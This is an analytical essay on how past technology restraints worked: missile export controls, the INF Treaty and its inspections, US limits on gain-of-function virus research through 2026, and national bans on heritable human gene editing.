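Threats to cut off credit work on a government that needs American credit, but North Korea had almost no economic ties with the United States to lose. It obtained Scuds from Egypt, copied them, and enlarged the design into the Nodong, which had a range of about 1,000 km. It then sold the technology, and Graham and Mistry identify the Nodong as the basis of Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri.

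None of the three countries belonged to the MTCR. Pakistan also bought missile technology from China, which had promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines but had not joined. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese and Pakistani organisations in 1993 over the trade, but Pakistan later built missiles with a range of 2,000 km.

The regime may even have helped the sellers that stayed outside it. When most suppliers withdraw but demand remains, the few left "have the market increasingly to themselves", according to one analysis from the Arms Control Association. A country that has already paid to develop a missile then has a good commercial reason not to join.

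Mistry's assessments are probably the most useful because they distinguish delay from prevention. In *Containing Missile Proliferation*, Mistry writes that the regime thwarted several regional powers in its first decade, but that North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, India and Israel later tested medium-range missiles. *Beyond the MTCR* (Mistry 2003) concludes that such arrangements may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent it from eventually building them. Pikayev (2001) argues that the North Korean and Iranian launches in 1998 had already shown that the regime was inadequate.

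Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, is more positive, finding that the spread of such missiles "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". According to the Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and only four were still candidates in 2012. The worst suppliers in 1987 were western European, and most of that trade stopped.

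Supporters also point to Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, which all gave up missile or space-rocket programmes. But an article from the Arms Control Association calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best". The critics have a point about cause, since South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection and the end of the Cold War reduced demand elsewhere. But they seem to undervalue delay. Condor II was delayed long enough that its backers ran out of money and an elected president decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Delay did less in North Korea, where the government went on wanting missiles for decades and by 2017 was testing ones that could reach the United States.

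### The Hague Code and a looser MTCR

In 2002 governments added a broader agreement, the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. Subscribers promise to report each year on their missile policies and to notify one another before launching a ballistic missile or space rocket. The Code is politically but not legally binding, and it bans no missiles. It has 145 subscribers, but it sets no deadline for the notices and does not firmly define which missiles they should cover, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan have stayed out.

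Advance notice of a test can prevent someone from mistaking it for an attack, which is useful even if it doesn't reduce the number of missiles. At the May 2026 meeting of the Code's subscribers, Japan raised the damage that Russia had done in Ukraine with North Korean ballistic missiles, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*. Russia is a member of the MTCR, but the guidelines cover members' exports, not their imports.

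The United States has been loosening its interpretation of the MTCR, mostly to sell drones. It first proposed changes to the other partners in 2017, but the regime decides by consensus and the partners did not all agree. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided on its own to treat some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial for their export. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

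In January 2025 President Biden went further with a memorandum that gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to "certain partners" with strong export controls, and to support some of those countries' missile and space-rocket programmes. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) presented this as a way to strengthen allies and the American defence industry.

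Vann Van Diepen, a former acting Assistant Secretary of State who worked on nonproliferation, warned in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that other suppliers could claim the same discretion to arm their own friends, especially by labelling the goods as space technology. The warning is persuasive because the MTCR has no authority to reject another country's interpretation. The memorandum did reaffirm the ban on exporting Category I factories.

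In September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. An American official explained that the United States did not want to cede the market to Turkey and China.

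The loosening has continued in 2026. On 20 August the White House published a space transportation policy that gives officials 120 days, until about 18 December, to update export controls to favour sales to allies. Earlier promises of this kind have mostly failed to reach the detailed regulations, as CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* complains. In *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Embree and Fein (2026) want Congress to remove most of the MTCR controls from American law. They argue that the controls only benefit China, Iran and Russia, which ignore them. In early December 2026 the United States is still a partner and the guidelines still contain the presumption of denial, but Washington has largely stopped applying it to large drones.

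### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty began with an arms race in Europe. In 1976 the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km. In 1979 NATO decided to negotiate while preparing to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. Soviet leaders refused, and their negotiators walked out in November 1983 after the first American missiles arrived. The negotiators eventually returned, and in 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted on-site inspection in principle.

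The treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, ballistic or cruise, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It applied worldwide and covered both conventional and nuclear missiles. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union probably agreed to give up more in part because the Pershing II could hit its territory within minutes, while the SS-20 could not reach most of the United States.

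Each side listed the locations of its missiles, launchers and support sites, and in the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the sites to check the numbers. They watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, then returned to confirm that the bases had closed. Each side could also make surprise visits, 20 a year at first and later 10. The inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country, and their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

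Each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk in Russia because it still made a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They measured vehicles leaving the plant and could X-ray the large missile canisters. The images let the inspectors tell the two missiles apart but revealed little else about the design.

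All these inspections stopped in May 2001, as the treaty provided. After that, each side could check the other's compliance only with satellites and other intelligence. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 km and accused the United States of its own violations, chiefly installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire cruise missiles.

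In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had cheated. The treaty allowed longer-range missiles to be tested from a fixed launcher if they were meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired it over a shorter distance from a mobile one, and used the two series of tests to develop a banned weapon. In January 2019, Russia displayed what it said was the missile and gave its maximum range as 480 km. American officials did not attend, and a static display could not have established the missile's range.

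The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the INF Treaty on 2 August. The old inspections might not have caught the 9M729 missile, since they concentrated on declared sites and ballistic missiles. Restarting them would also have required Russia's agreement, and by then the two governments did not trust each other enough to negotiate new ones.

### Denying others and limiting oneself

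Under the MTCR, countries that have missile technology agree not to sell it to those that don't. Export controls on AI chips are also a form of supply denial. The INF Treaty was a mutual limit, in which each party gave up missiles of its own in exchange for the other doing the same. Proposals for rival governments to inspect each other's data centres follow this second model.

Supply denial is much easier to start, because the countries being denied the technology don't have to agree. Seven governments could set up the MTCR without consulting Argentina or North Korea, and they gave up some exports but none of their own missiles. But the excluded countries have promised nothing and have a strong reason to find another seller or learn to make the technology themselves. Blinder argues that rich countries also cite security to protect their markets for advanced technology. Many governments outside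 the regime are likely to believe this, even if it is unfair to the MTCR's founders.

Parties to a mutual limit must be able to check each other, because each gives up weapons it would want if the other cheated. That is why the INF Treaty needed resident inspectors and the MTCR did not. The treaty also needed a fairly even bargain. It became possible after NATO deployed missiles that the Soviet Union badly wanted removed, and it let both the United States and the Soviet Union keep their intercontinental missiles and those on ships and aircraft.

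The treaty bound only two countries, which became a weakness as others built up their missile forces. In 2006, Graham and Mistry proposed opening it to everyone, so that it would no longer divide countries into those allowed missiles and those denied them. The United States and Russia invited other countries to join in 2007, but none did. By 2019, China had the world's largest force of ground-launched missiles in the banned range, and the Trump administration cited this as another reason to leave the treaty. The United States had destroyed its own missiles in that range by 1991, so it had little to offer China in return for giving up its missiles.

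## Gain-of-function virus research from 2011

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. The disputed ones could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Inspectors could count missiles under the INF Treaty, but an altered virus is harder to find because it fits in a freezer. The scientist who made it may also have been trying to prevent a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work in 2012, and the US government has since suspended funding for it twice. In July 2026 the government barred federal money for the most dangerous kind, with no end date. These federal restraints work through grants, so they have stopped a good deal of research without making it illegal.

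### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu. By the end of 2011, health authorities had confirmed more than 500 human cases, nearly all caught from birds, and about 60% of those patients had died. The true death rate was probably lower, since mild cases often go unnoticed. The virus rarely passed from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it could ever do so easily.

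Two NIH-funded groups studied H5 bird flu in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each group found that a small number of genetic changes let an H5 virus spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. The ferrets infected this way survived, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the results made it hard to argue that H5N1 could never cause a human pandemic.

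Defenders of the work said that health officials could use it to learn which mutations to look for in birds, and that it gave governments a reason to prepare vaccines. Critics answered that a virus could gain the same ability through other mutations, and that countries sampled too few birds, too slowly, to use such a list. Both positions have some merit. After H5N1 began spreading in American dairy cattle in 2024, virologists did check its genes for changes like those in the ferret viruses, but it is less clear that the checks changed what any government did.

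The larger disagreement was about accidents. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk. They used records from American high-containment laboratories to estimate about a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would be infected by accident. They guessed that one such infection had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Together, these figures imply that each laboratory had roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Since a flu pandemic could kill many millions, even the low end came to about 2,000 expected deaths for each year one laboratory did the work.

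Fouchier replied that those records did not describe his laboratory, which had extra containment and vaccinated staff. He put the danger at less than one event in 33 billion years, more than three million times lower than the bottom of the critics' range. Much of the gap arises because Fouchier multiplied the chances of each safeguard failing, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and in a badly run laboratory several can easily fail at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range rests on some rough guesses, but Fouchier's figure is very hard to believe of any institution run by people, since 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe.

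### The voluntary stop of 2012

In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two studies without the methods. It reversed itself the following March, by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's paper, and both papers appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal, because it considered the manuscript controlled know-how.

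On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the work to the public and let governments review it. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February recommended extending the pause, and it lasted until 23 January 2013. When it ended, the researchers said that colleagues who relied on US funding should wait until the US government had set its conditions, which it did the next month.

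Like the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, the flu research pause covered a narrow set of experiments, and the scientists who could do them signed it. But most scientists left Asilomar in 1975 satisfied with an answer about containment, whereas the flu researchers resumed because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and their critics still disagreed.

### The funding pause of 2014

Accidents in American government laboratories reopened the argument. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July it admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a milder flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. The same month, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they made it harder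 to claim that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes.

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. It also asked researchers to halt such experiments already under way. The pause applied to projects that scientists could reasonably anticipate would make one of these viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals through the respiratory route. Studies of natural strains could continue unless they met that test.

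The pause first stopped 18 to 21 projects, depending on the count. An agency could exempt a project it considered urgently necessary for public health or national security, and NIH eventually exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. So about half the affected projects restarted before the pause ended. Some of the exempted MERS work aimed to produce mice that could catch the disease, which scientists needed to test treatments. Few critics had been worried about that work.

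NIH also commissioned a risk-benefit study of about 1,000 pages. It mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, so it could not settle the dispute between Fouchier and Lipsitch.

### What the definitions left out

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a framework under which a panel of officials would review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them. The review covered experiments expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill. Vaccine development and the tracking of natural strains were exempt.

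NIH decided which proposals to refer to the panel, which had reviewed only three by 2021. The panel approved new flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, the two scientists whose work had started the controversy, allowing them to resume that work with NIH money. Critics complained that these policies never restricted the most dangerous experiments, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine.

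The best-known gap was in the earlier pause. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH asked whether some of the planned experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued they did not, because the bat viruses were only distantly related to SARS and nobody had shown that they infected people. NIH agreed, on condition that the work stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Emails obtained by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know show that committee members debated whether the project needed stricter scrutiny before they let it through. One altered virus did later grow much better than its parent in mice, and NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

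Whether the rule applied depended on what a scientist could "reasonably anticipate", and the scientist proposing the experiment usually knew most about what to expect. An applicant who was honestly unsure about a virus that nobody had studied could therefore stay outside the rule. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious-disease institute, told the Senate that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. In 2024 NIH's deputy director told Congress that it had, in the generic sense of the term. Both statements are defensible because they use different definitions.

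### The effect of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic turned a debate among specialists into a partisan one. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, perhaps after scientists altered it, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. The viruses in the NIH-funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source, but that doesn't establish what other viruses the institute held.

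American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. In 2023 four of them, along with the National Intelligence Council, favoured an animal origin with low confidence, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident. In January 2025 the CIA also favoured a laboratory accident, with low confidence. That June an expert group at the World Health Organization found that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a leak because China had not shared data the group had asked for.

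Proof of where COVID-19 came from would settle less about gain-of-function research than both sides tend to assume. A laboratory accident could have involved an unaltered bat virus, and a natural origin would not show that laboratories are safe. Suspicion of a laboratory accident was still enough to produce a binding limit in Florida, which in 2023 banned research reasonably likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it. Florida was not a centre of such work, so it probably gave up little.

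### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a new policy that covered more pathogens and gave universities a larger role in identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime.

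NIH acted on the order in June 2025, saying it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight and suspend the rest, according to a University of Maine summary. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that NIH suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Few scientists had thought of tuberculosis as a pandemic risk, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure it. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use live pathogens.

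The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the old lists of pathogens and can apply to any microbe or toxin. It bars funding for research that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, more harmful or resistant to treatment, making a vaccine against it less effective, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

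Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes goes to a single independent board, which checks that it isn't banned and makes a recommendation. The funding agency still decides, but it no longer reviews its own proposals alone. If an experiment turns out to qualify for the ban, scientists must stop and report it within 24 hours. The board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the law against defrauding the government, so a university that knowingly certifies something false could be sued.

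The ban is not yet working as designed. Agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project on hold until NIH issues its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, still showed those projects as paused. Officials meant the suspension to last about four months, but it has lasted about a year and a half. NIH is also preparing to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which date from 1976, with a broader biosafety policy. It published a draft in August, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

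### Virologists and their critics

The American Society for Microbiology argues that the ban's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy chief would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. She expects the policy to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Lipsitch has wanted tighter control for more than a decade, but he thinks the policy's wording could prove too strict or too lax in practice.

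Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and one of the harshest critics of the research, rejects the complaint about definitions and says a usable one would take a few minutes to write. He thinks a few virologists benefit professionally from work whose risks fall on everyone else. In 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and they broadly agreed on red lines against biological weapons and mirror life but not on dangerous pathogens. Wain-Hobson points out that mirror life is perhaps ten years away, whereas altered bird-flu viruses have been in American freezers since 2011.

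The tuberculosis projects suggest that it would take longer. A test based on what scientists expect lets through experiments with uncertain results, as in Wuhan, while one based on what might conceivably happen catches work that almost nobody fears. The 2026 policy is meant to avoid both problems by sending doubtful cases to the board. But under a footnote, the possible benefits for medicines should be weighed against the harms, which brings back some of the judgement that a flat ban was supposed to remove. How the policy works in practice will depend largely on the board's first recommendations.

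### Beyond the funder's reach

The threat of losing grants can deter a university department that depends on them as much as a fine would, but funding conditions do not bind a laboratory that never applies. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping such research at every American institution would require a further statute. For now, universities that take federal life-science money must also report their privately funded work of this kind each year, while those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks.

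A 2022 experiment at Boston University illustrated the gap. Researchers there combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus, and NIH asked why nobody had told it. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to report it, and that the hybrid was less deadly to mice than the original strain. The separate federal Select Agent Program does cover private laboratories. It requires anyone who holds certain dangerous microbes to register and accept inspection, and it restricts a few kinds of experiment, but it has no general ban on making a pathogen more transmissible.

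Foreign governments can also fund research that the US government will not. In May 2013 a team in Harbin, China, published experiments with hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. US conditions applied to Fouchier's work in Rotterdam only because he had US funding.

These gaps have probably mattered less than they might have, because most of the known work relied on public grants and a company has little to gain from a more contagious flu. But the techniques are getting cheaper, and an experiment that needed a large NIH grant in 2011 may soon not need one. The new federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have the same weakness, since they bind only researchers with federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the rules to everyone,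 and notes that the text of a suitable law already exists.

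## Heritable gene editing from 2015

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo used for a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. American limits on gain-of-function research mostly depend on who funds it, but dozens of countries forbid heritable editing regardless of funding. A Chinese scientist did it anyway in 2018 and went to prison. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, though several companies have said since 2025 that they want to make embryo editing safe enough to use.

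### What can go wrong in an embryo

The usual tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which biologists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. A short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching DNA sequence, which the enzyme cuts. The cell then repairs the cut. It may rejoin the ends, often losing or adding a few letters of DNA, which can disable a gene. If scientists supply a correct version of the sequence, the cell sometimes copies that instead. To edit an embryo, they inject CRISPR into an egg at about the time of fertilisation, hoping to change every cell that develops from it, including the future child's eggs or sperm.

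One fault is an off-target change, where the enzyme cuts a similar sequence somewhere else. A cut in the right place can also go wrong, and occasionally the cell loses a whole chromosome. Newer methods called base editing and prime editing avoid cutting both strands of the DNA. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a study of prime editing in ordinary body cells in which fewer than one in 500 edits produced unintended insertions and deletions. Scientists have tested these methods much less in embryos.

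Mosaicism is harder to deal with. If CRISPR is still working after the egg has divided, it can edit some cells and miss others, or edit them differently. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and it takes them from the outer layer, which forms the placenta. If one cell in ten carries a harmful edit, these cells are scattered at random, and the clinic tests five, the chance that all five look normal is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A clean test is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the embryo is normal, and better editing tools help only if they leave fewer cells with harmful edits.

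Few couples need to take this risk. A fertility clinic can already test embryos and transfer one without the disease, so a couple needs editing only when every embryo would inherit it. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described in Undark, put births to such couples in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. More couples would need editing where an inherited disease is common, perhaps thousands for sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa.

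### The appeals of 2015

In March 2015, amid rumours that a Chinese laboratory had edited human embryos, two groups of scientists published appeals a week apart. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and colleagues called for a voluntary halt that included laboratory research. Lanphier ran a gene-editing company and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body for makers of cell and gene therapies. The other group, in *Science*, discouraged only attempts to make a gene-edited baby. It included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, as well as Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had organised the Asilomar conference 40 years earlier.

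In April Junjiu Huang's team in Guangzhou confirmed the rumours, reporting that it had tried to repair a blood-disease gene in 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies. Of the 54 surviving embryos the team tested, only four carried the intended repair, and it found both off-target changes and mosaicism.

American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington that December. Its organisers endorsed laboratory research but wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not say who would decide when society had reached a consensus, which left room for later disagreement. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies wrote that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict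 oversight, and it did not make consensus a condition. Some scientists took this as a softening of the 2015 position.

### A ban that Congress renews every year

Congress acted the same month as the summit. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, had added a short paragraph, called a rider, to the FDA's funding bill, which Congress had to pass.

Anyone who wants to try an unapproved drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA for an exemption from the approval rules. Ordinarily the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless officials object. The version of the rider in force for fiscal 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application involving an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never start, and going ahead without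 an exemption breaks federal drug law. The rider itself contains no penalty, does not mention babies, and does not restrict privately funded laboratory research.

A rider lasts only as long as the spending act it belongs to. Congress has renewed this one every year, but in 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee restored it. A single failure to renew it would end the ban, perhaps without much public attention. But staff copy the text forward by default, so removing the rider takes a deliberate change, and few politicians want to be responsible for designer babies.

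The rider's current renewal expires soon. On 2 September 2026, President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that runs to 11 December (Rego, 2026, *Trump signs stopgap bill to avoid shutdown*). It continues 2026 funding under the same conditions, which should include the rider. A House committee's bill for fiscal 2027, published by the U.S. Congress, repeats the rider word for word. If Congress dropped it, embryo editing would still need the FDA's permission, but the agency could review applications and decide on them.

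### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR on the couples' embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people naturally lack a working copy of the gene and resist infection. Twin girls known as Lulu and Nana were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child was born in 2019.

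The experiment had little medical purpose, because clinics could already wash sperm to keep the father's HIV from reaching the embryo. It also fell short of its own aims. The edits did not match the well-studied natural mutation, one twin seemed to have kept a working copy of the gene, and the data suggested mosaicism.

The journalist Antonio Regalado revealed the work on 25 November 2018 in *MIT Technology Review*, reporting on entries in a Chinese clinical trial register. The Associated Press, which He Jiankui had briefed in advance, reported the births within hours. He Jiankui posted videos online and, days later, defended the work at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known of the plan, and some had objected privately, but none had made it public.

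In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the team had forged ethics documents. A 2003 health ministry rule already forbade genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but it carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors used the general offence of practising medicine without a licence.

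China then amended its criminal code to ban implanting edited or cloned human embryos. The ban took effect in March 2021 and carries up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The court had convicted He Jiankui under an existing offence a year before the amendment passed, although BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls the amendment retrospective legislation to justify jailing him.

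The case first showed that the norm was weak, since an ambitious scientist could find doctors, patients and money for an experiment that the summit's organisers had called irresponsible. But the punishment seems to have strengthened the norm. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced plans to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

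It is hard to know how far He Jiankui's prison sentence deterred others, because he wanted his own work to become known eventually. The trial was in a public register, and the team had prepared its publicity. A clinic quietly selling the same service to rich clients would leave much less evidence, and an edited child looks like any other. Prison did not end He Jiankui's career. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that the research continues without support from the Chinese government.

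### The moratorium proposal and the WHO

In March 2019 *Nature* published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 co-signatories from seven countries, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. The group asked governments to pledge not to allow any pregnancy with an edited embryo for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave about two years' public notice, consulted other countries, judged the use justified and found broad agreement among its people. Laboratory research could continue throughout. The signatories preferred voluntary pledges to a treaty, partly so that each country could decide for itself.

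BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that Francis Collins, then NIH director, strongly backed the proposal. Doudna did not sign, preferring strict regulation to a moratorium that might last indefinitely and offer no route to responsible use. Baltimore disliked the word "moratorium" because it suggested firm rules in a field that was changing quickly. Other critics said that He Jiankui had ignored the existing guidance and would have ignored a moratorium too.

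Doudna's objection looks weak because the text set an end date for the blanket pledge and described how a country could proceed afterwards. The point about rogue scientists is stronger, since a government's pledge doesn't bind a laboratory until it becomes law. But a pledge might have pushed governments without a law to pass one, and it would have given them a date by which to decide what came next.

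The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee on gene editing in December 2018. Margaret Hamburg, one of its two chairs and a former head of the FDA, doubted that a vague moratorium was the answer. But in July 2019 the WHO's director-general asked national regulators not to allow work on heritable gene editing until they had properly considered its implications. In its final reports, published in July 2021, the committee offered a governance framework instead of a moratorium. It recommended a register of studies, a way to report illegal or unsafe work, and ethical conditions in patents and licences. Countries can choose how much of the framework to use.

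Some owners of gene-editing technology already restrict its use through licences. The Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre that licenses base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences for CRISPR tools prohibit use on the human germline. A company that broke this term could lose its licence. But non-profit laboratories need no written licence for internal research, and a patent has no force in a country where it is not registered.

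### Counting the bans

Françoise Baylis and colleagues made the most thorough count in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020). They looked for laws, regulations, guidelines, professional codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Of those 96 countries, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, though five of these allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it, and the documents in the other 21 did not settle the question.

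The figure of 75 includes guidelines without penalties as well as criminal statutes, so it is not a count of binding limits. The survey left out nearly half the world's countries and could not measure enforcement. Later statements tend to be vaguer. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes heritable editing as banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world, without giving a number.

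South Africa may have become an exception. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines list conditions for research on heritable editing, and Baylis and another critic, Katie Hasson, read this as permission. But the country's National Health Act of 2003 restricts manipulating the genetic material of embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being", and lawyers disagree about whether that phrase limits the whole ban. If it does, editing without cloning may be legal; otherwise, the research described in the guidelines would be a crime, since the guidelines cannot override the Act.

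Japan, by contrast, has tightened its rules. Its earlier guidelines prohibited returning an edited embryo to a womb but set no penalty, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 parliament made the act punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos grown from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must submit their plans and wait 60 days, and the government can order changes or stop the work. Japan's ban is now much stronger, but a recount by Baylis's method might not show the change.

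### Companies and their investors

In August 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, became the first founder to publicly announce a company that aimed to create gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). The company, called Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie launched Origin Genomics the same month. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company was still testing its methods on cells in September.

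At least two other companies have entered the field. Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio, in California, was raising money to edit embryos to prevent disease or produce desirable traits. Preventive, in San Francisco, has backing from Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Inshorts' *Biotech startup Preventive pushes boundary of embryo gene editing*. Preventive says it aims to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic diseases.

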